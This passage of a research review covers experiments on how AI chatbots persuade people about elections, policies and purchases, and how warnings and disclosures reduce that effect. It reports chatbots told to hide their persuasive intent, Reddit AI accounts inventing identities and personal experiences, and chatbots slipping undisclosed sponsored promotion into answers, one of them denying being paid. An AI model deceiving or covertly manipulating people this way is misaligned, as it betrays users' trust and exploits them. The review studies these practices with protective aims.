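Each gap combines the effects of two chatbots persuading people in opposite directions, so each chatbot's own effect is smaller. If both American chatbots were equally persuasive, each moved people by about 1.4 points. That is close to the 1.2 points that Coppock and colleagues measured for one campaign advertisement, although they asked how favourably people saw one candidate rather than which of two they preferred.

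These averages cover both supporters and opponents of the chatbot's candidate. In the US, Lin and colleagues found that the chatbots changed preferences mostly among opponents. This makes sense, since someone who already rates Harris at the end of the scale can't move further towards her. Supporters instead became about 2 points more likely to say they would vote.

The American gap was also wider among people who leaned towards Trump. It was about 3.7 points for someone one standard deviation on Trump's side of the average, and about 2.1 for someone equally far on Harris's side. Because opponents of the chatbot's candidate accounted for most of the movement, the larger figure probably reflects Trump supporters whom the pro-Harris chatbot moved towards Harris. In Canada and Poland, the gap did not detectably depend on which candidate people initially favoured.

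Some people also changed how they said they would vote. In Canada, people who talked to a chatbot arguing for Mark Carney were 8.4 percentage points more likely to choose him than those who talked to one arguing for Pierre Poilievre, and the pro-Poilievre chatbot gave Poilievre a 9.8-point advantage. In the US, the advantages were 3.1 points for Harris and 2.2 for Trump. When Lin and colleagues compared voting intentions before and after the conversations in these two countries, they found no clear difference between the candidates' supporters and opponents.

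The effects may have been smaller in the US because American voters already knew a great deal about both candidates, or because their party loyalty is stronger. The gap in the US also depended on the subject of the conversation. It was about 3.8 points for policy and about 2.0 for the candidates' personalities.

A fourth experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise some psychedelic drugs, measured the effect on opponents directly. Among 99 people who strongly opposed the measure, those who talked to a chatbot that argued for it ended up 14.8 points more favourable than a control group (interval 6.0 to 23.7). Among 209 strong supporters, a chatbot that argued against the measure lowered support by 5.6 points. Holding strong views evidently didn't make people very resistant to persuasion. But hardly anyone's sense of who they are depends on psychedelics policy, so the contrast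 with the presidential race is at least consistent with group identity limiting persuasion to some extent.

Telling the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence reduced the gap by 59% in Canada and 78% in Poland. In Canada, the ordinary pro-Poilievre chatbot raised his share of the vote among participants by 7.2 points, while the version told to avoid facts raised it by 2.5. The instruction may also have made the chatbots worse in other ways, as in the conspiracy experiments. Still, such a large drop is hard to explain if voters were responding only to which side the chatbot was on, and not to its evidence.

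### A chatbot from a rival country

A chatbot has no party or nationality, but the company that makes it has a home country. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, told 403 Americans that they would talk to either a new American model called DiscoveryAI or a new Chinese one called ZhengheAI. Both were actually OpenAI's GPT-4o. The chatbot argued against each person's view on one of two claims: that some government surveillance is necessary for national security, or that social media makes people stupid.

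Before the conversation, people trusted the "Chinese" model's intentions less than the "American" model's, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, though they thought it just as competent. It still persuaded them about as well. Averaged over both models, attitudes moved 10.4 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's position. People who talked to the "Chinese" model argued back no more than the others and conceded points about as often.

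The experiment had no control group, and participants had to start on one side or the other. Some people with weak opinions would have drifted towards the middle anyway, so the 10.4 points may overstate how persuasive GPT-4o was. This applies equally to both labels, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them. The comparison's imprecision is a bigger concern. The data make a difference of 5 points or more unlikely, but are compatible with one of 2 or 3 points.

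The researchers also measured collective narcissism, the belief that one's own nation is exceptional and that others fail to appreciate it. People who scored higher on it changed their minds less, whichever country they thought the model came from. The researchers had predicted that they would resist only the Chinese model, so this finding needs to be replicated. Researchers could also test a subject on which the two countries' interests conflict, since Americans may be warier of a Chinese chatbot when it discusses Taiwan than when it discusses social media.

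### Chatbots that claim to be one of us

A chatbot can also claim a group identity it doesn't have. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Some of the accounts tailored their replies to the age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics that another AI model had inferred from the user's earlier posts. After the researchers told the moderators in March, the forum's users and Reddit condemned the experiment, and the researchers withdrew their paper.

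*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments these accounts posted. In 43% of them, the AI claimed an identity of its own, such as a profession, a nationality or being a trauma survivor. In 46%, it referred to the identity of the person it was answering or of some other group. About 65% of the comments appealed to personal experience, which the AI could only have invented.

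Forum users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind, and the accounts received some. But the public data don't show which version of the AI wrote which comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed studied the content of the comments rather than their effect. So it isn't known whether the false identities helped. If they worked like the partisan messengers in the geoengineering experiment, they would have made readers trust the AI a good deal more and agree with it slightly more.

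### Tailoring the argument to the person

A chatbot can fit its arguments to someone's personality or the groups they belong to, instead of pretending to share their identity. Salvi and colleagues (2025) provide some of the best-known evidence that this helps. As Jaidka and Ahmed summarise the experiment, people who debated an AI that had personal information about them changed their attitudes more than people who debated a human. The AI's advantage was smaller without that information. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) also argue for tailoring in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, based on four studies of political advertisements matched to people's personalities.

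Other experiments have found little or no benefit from personalisation. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 information about each reader, but its tailored messages were not significantly more persuasive than generic ones. Argyle and colleagues found the same for their customised messages. In the far larger experiments in *Levers*, personal information added 0.4 points. In Poland, Lin and colleagues estimated that removing personalisation from the standard chatbot shrank the gap it opened up by 1.6 points, with an interval from a 6.0-point decrease to a 2.9-point increase.

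The Polish estimate is too imprecise to be of much use. Most of these studies could have missed a gain of about a point, but *Levers* would have detected a large one. Perhaps Salvi and colleagues' AI used the information it had unusually well, or their smaller experiment overestimated the benefit by chance. Personality may also be more useful to a persuader than age or party, which would explain why Simchon and colleagues were more successful.

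Parallel updating suggests a more general reason why tailoring adds so little. If Democrats and Republicans respond in much the same way to the same facts, a persuader gains little by giving each group different ones. Party is also a poor predictor of what a particular person thinks. In *Reasoning about climate change*, partisanship had correlations of 0.34 and 0.44 with beliefs about the climate, so it accounted for only 12% to 19% of the variation in those beliefs. Most of the Republicans in the paper's samples accepted that humans are changing the climate. A chatbot that assumed they didn't would use much of the conversation to argue for something they already believed. It could avoid this by first asking people what they think.

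## Does knowing that a chatbot is trying to persuade reduce its effect?

The most persuasive prompt in *Levers* told the models to use facts and evidence and to hide their persuasive intent from users. Ben might react differently to the same facts if he knew the chatbot was trying to persuade him. If it mentions asthma while helping him plan his commute, the remark seems helpful, but it looks like part of a sales pitch once he learns that the campaign for the traffic charge wrote the chatbot's instructions.

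Persuasion knowledge is what a person knows or suspects about an attempt to persuade them. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) criticised earlier theories for ignoring it and described how people learn what persuaders want, which tactics they use and how to cope with them. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) includes both familiarity with common tactics and assumptions about the persuader's goals. Someone can have one without the other. For example, a person may know the usual advertising tactics but not realise that they are looking at an advertisement.

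### How a warning could protect people

A warning gives people a chance to prepare counterarguments. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) includes two experiments that Petty and Cacioppo published in 1977. Participants learned the topic and position of a message they would disagree with, wrote down their thoughts and then received the message. Afterward, their views were about three-quarters of a standard deviation further from the message's position than those of people who received no message.

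The psychologist Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of reactance offers a different explanation. People value their freedom to hold an opinion, so if Ben feels that someone is pushing him, he may get angry and oppose the charge more firmly to show that he still can. He could also doubt the source. Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015) note in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* that dismissing a speaker takes less effort than answering each argument.

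Wood and Quinn's meta-analysis helps to separate these explanations. Across 17 studies, warned people were 0.38 standard deviations less persuaded than people who received the same message without a warning (95% interval 0.28 to 0.48). In six experiments that varied how much the topic affected participants, warnings reduced persuasion by 0.92 standard deviations when the topic affected them closely and by almost nothing when it didn't. In three experiments, including two of those six, distracting people between the warning and the message removed the warning's effect. Distraction makes it hard to prepare counterarguments, but people can still get angry or distrust a speaker while distracted.

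Reactance theory also implies that warning people of an intent to persuade should work better than telling them only the topic and position. The two kinds of warning had about the same effect (0.45 and 0.42), though only a few studies tested each.

Warnings can also briefly have the opposite effect. While people waited for a message, they moved towards its position by 0.37 standard deviations on average. Wood and Quinn think people did this to avoid feeling gullible later, since the shift disappeared when researchers cancelled the message.

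Inoculation gives people practice in resisting arguments, whereas forewarning leaves them to think of their own counterarguments. William McGuire developed inoculation in 1961 by analogy with vaccination. People first encounter a weakened argument, which prompts them to build defences against stronger ones. According to *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), a 2010 meta-analysis found that the protection extends to arguments the inoculation didn't cover. Newer versions teach people to recognise tactics such as scapegoating. In one field experiment, researchers showed 90-second videos of this kind to about 5.4 million YouTube users.

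### Labels that identify the author

Chatbot users could be given three kinds of information. They learn from an AI label that a machine wrote the text, and from a disclosure of intent what somebody told this particular chatbot to do. AI literacy teaching covers what chatbots in general can do, but leaves users to judge whether the one they are using is doing it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to give people only the first kind, by telling them when they are talking to an AI.

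In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read a GPT-4o message in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. Support rose by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The AI label made no detectable difference compared with no label (0.1 points, interval −1.7 to 2.0). Compared with the human label, it may have reduced persuasion slightly (by 1.0 point, interval −0.8 to 2.9).

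The word "expert" might have offset some readers' distrust of AI. Even so, the experiment makes a large effect of authorship unlikely, at least on issues where few people have firm views.

Noels and colleagues describe other studies in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them. The results needn't conflict, because people can think less of a source and still accept what it tells them. In one study they review, people who learned that an AI had written some advice rated the source as less competent but were just as willing to use the advice.

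### Disclosing the chatbot's instructions

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, by Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr, compares an AI label with a disclosure of intent. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each chatted with GPT-5.6-terra, an OpenAI model, about one of 60 policy positions that had proved easy to argue for in *Levers*. The model had the same persuasive prompt in every chat, and the survey presented the chat as outreach from a campaign.

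One group saw no label. Another saw a prominent "AI generated" label before and during the chat. The last group saw the label and also read that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and hide that goal. This group also read which position the chatbot would defend and how it would argue.

| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (points) | People who openly disagreed in the chat |
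|---|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 | 7.1% |
| AI label | 13.1 | 7.5% |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 | 15.5% |

The instructions reduced persuasion by 6.8 points (interval 4.4 to 9.2) compared with no label. Only 79% of the people who saw them remembered them afterwards. If the instructions worked only on those people, the reduction among them was about 8.6 points.

The label probably failed partly because 98% of people who didn't see it already knew they were talking to an AI. But this can't fully explain why labels fail. In Gallegos and colleagues' study, only 31% of people who saw no label thought an AI had written the message, and adding a label didn't make the message less persuasive there either. A better explanation is that knowing who wrote an argument doesn't show whether it is one-sided.

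A chatbot instructed to recommend the traffic charge would do so whether or not the charge was a good idea, so its recommendation isn't evidence for the charge. Ben wouldn't learn this from being told only that the adviser is an AI. The hospital figures it cites may still be good evidence, which could be why disclosing the chatbot's aim to persuade halved the effect instead of removing it.

People who read the instructions also reported arguing back more in their heads and feeling colder towards the chatbot, but they weren't clearly angrier. This fits counterarguing and doubt about the source better than reactance. But they answered these questions after rating the policy, so some may have reported more counterarguing because they hadn't changed their minds. The chat messages are better evidence because people wrote them before the final ratings, and open disagreement in them roughly doubled.

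Some of the reduction may be underreporting, because people who have just read that a chatbot will try to change their opinion may not want to admit that it succeeded. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also can't tell which part of the disclosure mattered. Reading that the chatbot was supposed to hide its goal may have made people more suspicious than learning the goal itself.

The remaining 6.3 points are a change from before the chat to after it, with no control group that discussed something else. The issues were also unusually easy to persuade people on. The result shows that an openly persuasive chatbot can still change minds, but not how much it would do so on an average issue. Campaigns also have a reason to avoid such openness, since people who read the instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign. A disclosure rule would therefore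 need a way to check that campaigns report their real instructions.

### A short lesson about AI

Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a milder message in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Before the conversation, some participants read that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that people can prompt them to persuade, manipulate or emphasise one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, such warnings reduced attitude change by 48% (interval 37% to 59%).

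The reductions were fairly small in points. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy, and the warning reduced its effect by 1.8 points. In the second, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions, and the same general warning reduced its effect by 3.2 points, though the interval around that estimate just included zero.

Some people in the second experiment also learned which way the chatbot would argue. This more specific warning reduced persuasion by 3.5 points, hardly more than the general warning did. But the comparison is too imprecise to reliably detect a difference of about 3 points, which is nearly as large as the effect of either warning.

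People read the general warning just before talking to a chatbot, so many probably took it as a hint about that chatbot. A lesson at school might have much less effect on a conversation months later, but these experiments didn't test that. The older research on inoculation doesn't settle the question either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) points out that most of it used fixed messages, whereas a chatbot can mix manipulation with real help in the same conversation.

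### Advertising inside the answers

An advertiser has less reason than a campaign to disclose that it is trying to persuade, and a chatbot can work a product into an otherwise useful reply. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that did this and had 179 people use it for tasks such as planning meals and writing cover letters. Some got no advertisements, some got hidden ones, and some got advertisements with a "Sponsored" link below the reply.

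Most people who got advertisements noticed brands in the replies, but fewer recognised the mentions as advertising. Some thought the links were references. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link said they hadn't noticed it, and only four people clicked on it. More people than that asked the chatbot about the advertising, and one complained that the chatbot had denied being paid.

With GPT-4o, people rated the chatbot with hidden advertisements as more credible and helpful than the one without them. They gave lower ratings when the link was present, and those who realised what was happening often called it manipulative. Each group had only about 30 people, so these comparisons are rough. Tang and colleagues measured opinions of the chatbot, not whether anyone bought anything.

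Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured choices by asking 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book to receive. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. The table also shows how well people could identify the sponsored books afterwards, measured as the average share of the books they named that were sponsored. People who noticed no bias were counted as zero.

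| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book | Correctly identified promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot lists sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot promotes sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot promotes sponsored books and hides it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The warning and labels together reduced the share who picked a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. A reduction of more than about 12 points is unlikely, and even a 12-point reduction would remove only about a third of the promoting chatbot's advantage over the one that just listed sponsored books first. The researchers tested the labelled version a few weeks after the unlabelled one, so the comparison is less reliable than one within a single experiment.

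This result is much weaker than those of the political experiments, although people again learned that the chatbot would promote something. One likely reason is that choosing a book matters too little for people to prepare a defence. In Wood and Quinn's analysis, warnings similarly did almost nothing on unimportant topics. People choosing a book may also have no earlier opinion to defend.

The labels also drew attention to the promoted books, but the chatbots often worked by describing the other books flatly or adding caveats to them. People were more likely to choose a promoted book in conversations where the chatbot did this more. After the experiment, Salvi and colleagues explained the promotion and let people reconsider whether to keep their book or take a dollar instead. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points among people who had talked to a promoting chatbot, even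 if they had seen the warning. Apparently, people learned something from the full explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels.

### Do warnings also make people reject accurate information?

A warning that halves persuasion could protect people from bad arguments but also lead them to dismiss good ones. Orchinik and Rand found that their warnings didn't significantly reduce trust in generative AI in general. Trust fell by an estimated 0.8 points out of 100, and a fall of more than about 2.4 points is unlikely. But people who trust AI in general can still dismiss a true claim from the chatbot they are using, and neither experiment compared accurate arguments with inaccurate ones.

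Rauchfleisch and Jungherr instructed their chatbot to argue from facts, so the disclosure probably prevented some persuasion by true claims. That isn't necessarily a loss, because Ben could believe every figure about asthma and still suspect, correctly, that the chatbot had left out what the charge would cost people on low incomes.

The evidence on inoculation is encouraging but indirect. *AI Watchdog* cites a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people in which inoculation made people better at telling reliable from unreliable information without making them distrust everything. It also cites five studies with 7,286 people in which training against emotional manipulation helped people spot the tactic. That training helped them tell true from false only when the researchers also reminded them to think about accuracy.

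A direct test would give people the same warning before they talked to a chatbot that argued either for or against a conspiracy theory. Suppose each chatbot shifts belief by 12 points without a warning. If the warning reduced both effects to 6 points, it would have made people harder to persuade but no better at recognising the truth. If it reduced the accurate chatbot's effect to 10 points and the misleading one's to 4, it would also have made people better at recognising the truth.

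Chatbots might be able to correct false beliefs without being told to persuade. *Just the Facts* found that a chatbot instructed only to inform reduced belief in conspiracy theories about as much as the standard version did. Its operator could show users those instructions without revealing any plan to change their minds.

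## How can an experiment show which route a chatbot used?

Suppose 1,000 people chat with a chatbot that argues for the traffic charge, and their average support rises by 8 points. Some may have learned that fumes cause asthma attacks. Others may have felt afraid, or deferred to a machine that seemed expert. Each of these explanations fits this rise, so an experiment can tell them apart only where they predict different results.

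### The standard experiment

Most large chatbot experiments follow the same steps. Participants rate their agreement with a statement, and a computer randomly assigns them to a persuasive chatbot or an active control, which chats about something unrelated. After the conversation, they rate the statement again. In the experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues measured agreement each time by averaging answers to three questions, each on a 0 to 100 scale.

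The control group is necessary because ratings change even when nobody argues. People who give an extreme answer the first time often give a milder one the second time. Random assignment makes this change about equal in both groups, so comparing the groups cancels it out.

Researchers also adjust for the first rating, usually with an equation like

second rating = a + b × first rating + c × group + chance error,

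where "group" is 1 for the persuasive chatbot and 0 for the control, and c is the effect. Most of the variation in the second ratings comes from opinions people already had. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 24 and the first and second are correlated at 0.78, the adjustment reduces the unexplained variation to 24 × √(1 − 0.78²), or about 15. With 1,000 people per group, the standard error falls from 1.07 points to 0.67. Without the first ratings, the researchers would need about 2.6 times as many people for the same precision.

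### Demand effects, dropout and ceilings

Even with random assignment, someone who has just heard a chatbot argue for the charge may guess that the researchers hope to see more support, and report more to please them. This is called a demand effect. An active control doesn't remove it, because people who chatted about cats and dogs get no such hint.

One check is to ask participants again much later. Hackenburg and colleagues found that part of the AI's effect remained after several months, which is hard to explain if people were only trying to please the researchers. Another check is to measure something that requires money or effort from the participant.

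Dropout causes bias when different kinds of people leave each group. If people who dislike the chatbot's arguments quit, those who remain will look easier to persuade. In the four experiments with expert persuaders, between 3.5% and 5.0% of participants left after being matched with a partner but before giving a final answer. In two of them, the rate differed between conditions.

The researchers dealt with this by calculating Lee bounds, which show how much the difference in dropout could matter at worst. Suppose 96% of the chatbot group finish but only 94% of the control group do. The researchers remove the surplus 2% from the chatbot group, once by removing the people with the highest final ratings and once by removing those with the lowest. If the ratings are bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 15, each removal changes the average by about 0.8 points, so an effect of 8 points would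 lie between about 7.2 and 8.8. In the actual experiments, the AI's lead over humans stayed above zero even at the lower bound.

A ceiling effect occurs when people's ratings are already so high that they have little room to rise. If Anna already rates the charge at 95, a chatbot can add at most 5 points. Such limits can look like a psychological difference between supporters and opponents. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people whose initial support was fairly low (the 25th percentile) and 3.7 among those whose support was fairly high (the 75th). They note that supporters may simply have had less room to change.

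### Why measuring a mechanism doesn't prove it

Researchers often ask participants after a chat how much they learned or what they felt, or have them list their thoughts. They then multiply two numbers to estimate how much of the chatbot's effect went through a mediator such as learning. In an invented example, the chatbot raises reported learning by 20 points compared with the control chat. Among people who talked to the chatbot, each extra point of reported learning goes with 0.2 more points of support for the charge. Learning then seems to account for 20 × 0.2 = 4 of the 8 points by which the chatbot raised support.

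The 20 is trustworthy because the researchers randomly assigned the chatbot, but they didn't randomly assign how much people learned, so the 0.2 is not trustworthy. Perhaps half of the participants are agreeable people who rate their learning 10 points higher and also change their opinion by 2 points more. The 0.2 would then reflect only agreeableness, and the calculation would attribute 4 points to learning even if learning had no effect.

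To rule this out, researchers have to assume that among people with the same treatment and background, the level of the mediator is as good as random. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (2010) points out that no direct test can confirm this assumption, even in a randomised experiment. It recommends sensitivity analysis, which here would mean calculating how strong an influence agreeableness would need to have to wipe out the result.

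Mediators also tend to be correlated. If the facts that teach Ben about asthma also frighten him, a study that measures only learning will attribute the effect of fear to learning. The statistics blog Data Colada argues that this bias affects virtually every published mediation analysis, and adds that the outcome can influence the mediator. For example, Ben might notice that he has changed his mind and conclude that he learned a lot.

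An experiment on charitable giving suggests that this happens. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about seven mechanisms that might have led them to donate, including emotion, anticipated regret and concrete plans to act. People rated the AI higher than professional canvassers on all seven, and on each of the 14 questions used to measure them. The researchers suggest that these ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

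Comparing the averages of randomly assigned groups is somewhat better. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), the first experiment combined five models with three types of persuasive conversation. Across these 15 combinations, how much people felt they had learned, on average, correlated at 0.87 with the effect on support for a petition. Agreeable people should be spread evenly over the groups, so agreeableness can't explain the correlation. But the conversations that taught people more may also have been better argued, and people who were more convinced may still have overstated what they learned.

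Measuring beliefs more often shows when people change their minds, but not why. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked participants for their belief after every message from GPT-5. Of 84 people, 44 hardly changed their belief, while the other 40 changed theirs a lot early on and then moved partway back. Their method of sorting people would have produced two groups from almost any data, and they acknowledge that the split mostly reflects how much people's beliefs changed overall. Asking the same question after every message may also make people stick to their earlier answers.

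### Changing the mechanism itself

Researchers can get better evidence by changing the suspected mechanism and seeing whether persuasion changes too. *Just the Facts* did this by telling a chatbot to avoid evidence. Researchers then need to check that the instruction worked, for example that an emotional prompt aroused emotion.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues included such a check when they compared eight strategies for getting people to sign petitions. They asked participants how strongly they had experienced the mechanism behind each strategy, and each strategy generally scored highest on its own mechanism. These answers are also self-reports, so people who were convinced may have rated every mechanism higher. The researchers reduced this problem by comparing each strategy with the other persuasive strategies instead of with the control chat.

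Even a successful prompt usually changes several things at once. A chatbot that tells more stories has less room for facts. In the experiments with expert persuaders, limiting the AI's speed and the length of its messages also made it seem more human, by 7.5 points out of 100. An emotional prompt may also frighten only parents, and the experiment would then show only how fear affects parents. *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010) warns that experiments can't overcome every problem of this kind.

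The best remedy is to change the same mechanism in several ways. If extra claims persuade people when the chatbot's speed is fixed, when the length of its replies is fixed and when a human makes the claims, then speed, length and the machine itself are poor explanations. This takes more than one experiment. Rohrer and colleagues (2022) similarly argue that a single study can rarely settle questions that combine mechanisms and moderators.

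Researchers can also design a task in which only one route works. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses such a task to test whether a persuader has to work out what the other person knows and wants. The persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three proposals, for example on AI policy. Each proposal affects three things, such as safety and the speed of development, so there are nine facts to know. At the start, the target doesn't know four of them. If it learns all four, it will choose a proposal the persuader doesn't want, but if it learns only the right two, it will choose the persuader's.

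In some games the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, and in others it had to ask. In the first experiment, the target was a computer program that changed its choice only when new facts made another proposal better by its own values, so charm and rhetoric were useless. OpenAI's o3 did very well when it could see this information, but no better than chance when it had to ask. Human persuaders did moderately well in both cases.

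When people replaced the program as targets, o3 persuaded them better than human persuaders did, but the difference was statistically significant only when o3 could see what the targets knew and valued. So a chatbot that was bad at drawing out someone's views could still persuade people, probably with rhetoric that had no effect on the program. This fits the small benefit of personalisation in other experiments. o3 dates from 2025, so newer models may be better at asking the right questions.

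### How many people does it take to find a moderator?

To test a moderator, researchers cross it with the type of chat, as in the imagined experiment that combined self-affirmation with persuasive and neutral chats. They then look for an interaction, meaning that the chatbot's effect differs between the two levels of the moderator. Detecting an interaction takes far more participants than detecting the chatbot's effect itself.

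Take 1,000 people in each group and an unexplained standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error of the chatbot's effect is

15 × √(1/1000 + 1/1000) ≈ 0.67.

Now suppose half of the people in each group are parents, and the researchers want to know whether the chatbot persuades parents more. The effect on parents depends on only 500 people per group, so its standard error is 15 × √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 0.95. The same is true for everyone else. The standard error of the difference between the two effects is

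√(0.95² + 0.95²) ≈ 1.34,

twice that of the main effect.

If the chatbot moves parents by 10 points and others by 6, the average effect is 8 and the difference is 4. The average effect is 12 standard errors from zero, but the difference is 3. For the difference to be 12 standard errors from zero too, its standard error would have to be a quarter as large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so this takes 4² = 16 times as many people, or 16,000 per group. The statistician Andrew Gelman popularized this rule in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018).

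In practice, a difference of 3 standard errors is large enough to detect, but many moderators probably have smaller effects. For an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference, researchers need about 900 people per group, compared with about 3,500 for a 2-point difference and about 14,100 for a 1-point difference.

Small studies do much worse. Gelman considers a study just large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting its main effect, which means the effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero. A difference half as large, with twice the standard error, is 0.7 standard errors from zero, and the study has about an 11% chance of detecting it. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be statistically significant, so any significant estimate in the right direction will be at least 2.8 times the true difference. This is a good reason to distrust striking moderators from experiments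 with a few dozen people.

The figure of 16 holds only if the interaction is half the size of the main effect. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* explains that the required sample depends on whether the moderator weakens an effect, removes it or reverses it. Reversals are the easiest to detect. One example is when more thinking makes strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so. In an example from Data Colada, a study found an effect with 100 people in two groups, and the next study would need 800 to test a moderator that weakens this effect by 70%.

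Researchers sometimes compare whether two effects are significant instead of testing the difference between them, which is a mistake. Suppose a chatbot moves parents by 2.2 points and other people by 1.6, each with a standard error of 0.95. The difference is 0.6 points, with a standard error of 1.34, so the experiment doesn't show that the chatbot works only on parents, even though only the effect on parents is significant.

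Testing many moderators also raises the risk of false positives. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 14 characteristics that might affect the AI's lead over human persuaders. If none of them mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be a 51% chance of at least one significant result. After correcting for this, they found two moderators, initial attitude and knowledge of the issue. The AI's lead was 7.0 points among less knowledgeable people and 5.4 among more knowledgeable ones. But the study didn't randomly assign knowledge, so education or interest in politics could explain the difference. Researchers could test this by teaching randomly chosen participants about the issue beforehand.

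### What would count against each explanation?

The table lists a possible test for each main mechanism and moderator. In each test, the researchers would randomly assign what they vary.

| Mechanism or moderator | What to vary | What to measure besides attitude | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking about arguments | Strong or weak arguments, and high or low personal stakes | Listed thoughts | Strong arguments have the same advantage at high and low stakes |
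| Cues | The description of the source, with the same arguments | How expert the source seems | The source seems more expert but persuades no better, even at low stakes |
| Information | The number of different claims, at the same length and speed | A short quiz on the facts | People learn more but change their minds no more |
| Emotion | Neutral or emotional wording of the same facts | Feelings during the chat | Feelings get stronger but persuasion doesn't |
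| Warmth | A warm or neutral manner with the same arguments | Liking and trust | People like the chatbot more but change their minds no more |
| Attitude certainty | Feedback that makes people surer of their view before the chat | Certainty | People who became surer are just as easy to persuade |
| Thought confidence | Recalling times of confidence or doubt after the chat | Thoughts listed before the recall task | Attitudes follow the thoughts equally closely in both groups |
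| Self-affirmation | Writing about a valued trait or breakfast, then a persuasive or neutral chat | How threatening the message feels | Affirmation adds as much with the neutral chat as with the persuasive one |
| Group identity | Whether people see their party's position, and whether they hear an argument against it | Whether they remember the position | The argument works equally well with and without the position |
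| Persuasion knowledge | Whether people see the chatbot's instructions | Suspicion and open disagreement | People remember the instructions but are just as easy to persuade |

A null result is informative only if the extra measure shows that the change worked and the confidence interval is narrow. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand, for example, have already found the result in the row on group identity, although the party's position itself still changed opinions.

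Experiments can also test only the explanations somebody has thought of. For *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales read transcripts of the conspiracy-theory conversations in Costello and colleagues' 2024 study. They conclude that experiments mostly ignore what users believe about the AI itself. For example, someone who thinks the chatbot is naive or gullible may resist it for that reason. Transcripts can't show how much such beliefs matter, but they can help researchers decide what to vary in later experiments.

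### Can simulated people replace real ones?

If testing a moderator takes thousands of participants, having language models play them would be much cheaper. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested whether models respond to arguments as people do. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. Each pair contained one reply that had changed the original poster's mind and another to the same post that hadn't. Eight models then played the original poster and judged whether each reply would change their view.

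The best model, GPT-5.5, was right 59% of the time. Since half of the replies had succeeded, guessing would be right 50% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance a judge achieves. For GPT-5.5, it was (0.59 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or about 0.18. The worst model's kappa was 0.08.

Predicting how one stranger will react is hard, so low scores alone don't make the models useless for predicting averages. Their systematic errors are a bigger problem. The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. People were more often persuaded by replies that brought in new material, while the models' predictions favored replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also agreed with one another more than with people, so averaging several of them wouldn't remove the bias. A researcher comparing factual with emotional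 appeals would be using the models where their predictions differ most from people's reactions.

Moore, Goodman and colleagues tried to build a better simulated person. Their model stores the person's beliefs in a Bayesian network, a set of linked statements that each have a probability. A network for Ben might link "the charge would reduce fumes" and "the charge is unfair to poorer drivers" to "the city should adopt the charge". A language model splits each of the persuader's messages into separate points and identifies the beliefs each one affects. The program raises or lowers the probabilities of those beliefs, and the language model then writes a reply that fits the updated network.

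A good test of a simulated person is whether empty repetition persuades it. The researchers used a "naive" persuader that only repeated that a statement was true or false. Ordinary language models playing the target changed their beliefs more in response to it than to GPT-5. In one case, belief that governments should have the right to censor the internet started at 3% and hardly changed when GPT-5 argued against it, but rose to 92% when the naive persuader kept saying that the statement was false. The naive persuader ranked first or second out of six against ordinary models but last against the Bayesian network. A company that trained a chatbot on ordinary simulated users could therefore end up with one that relies on repetition.

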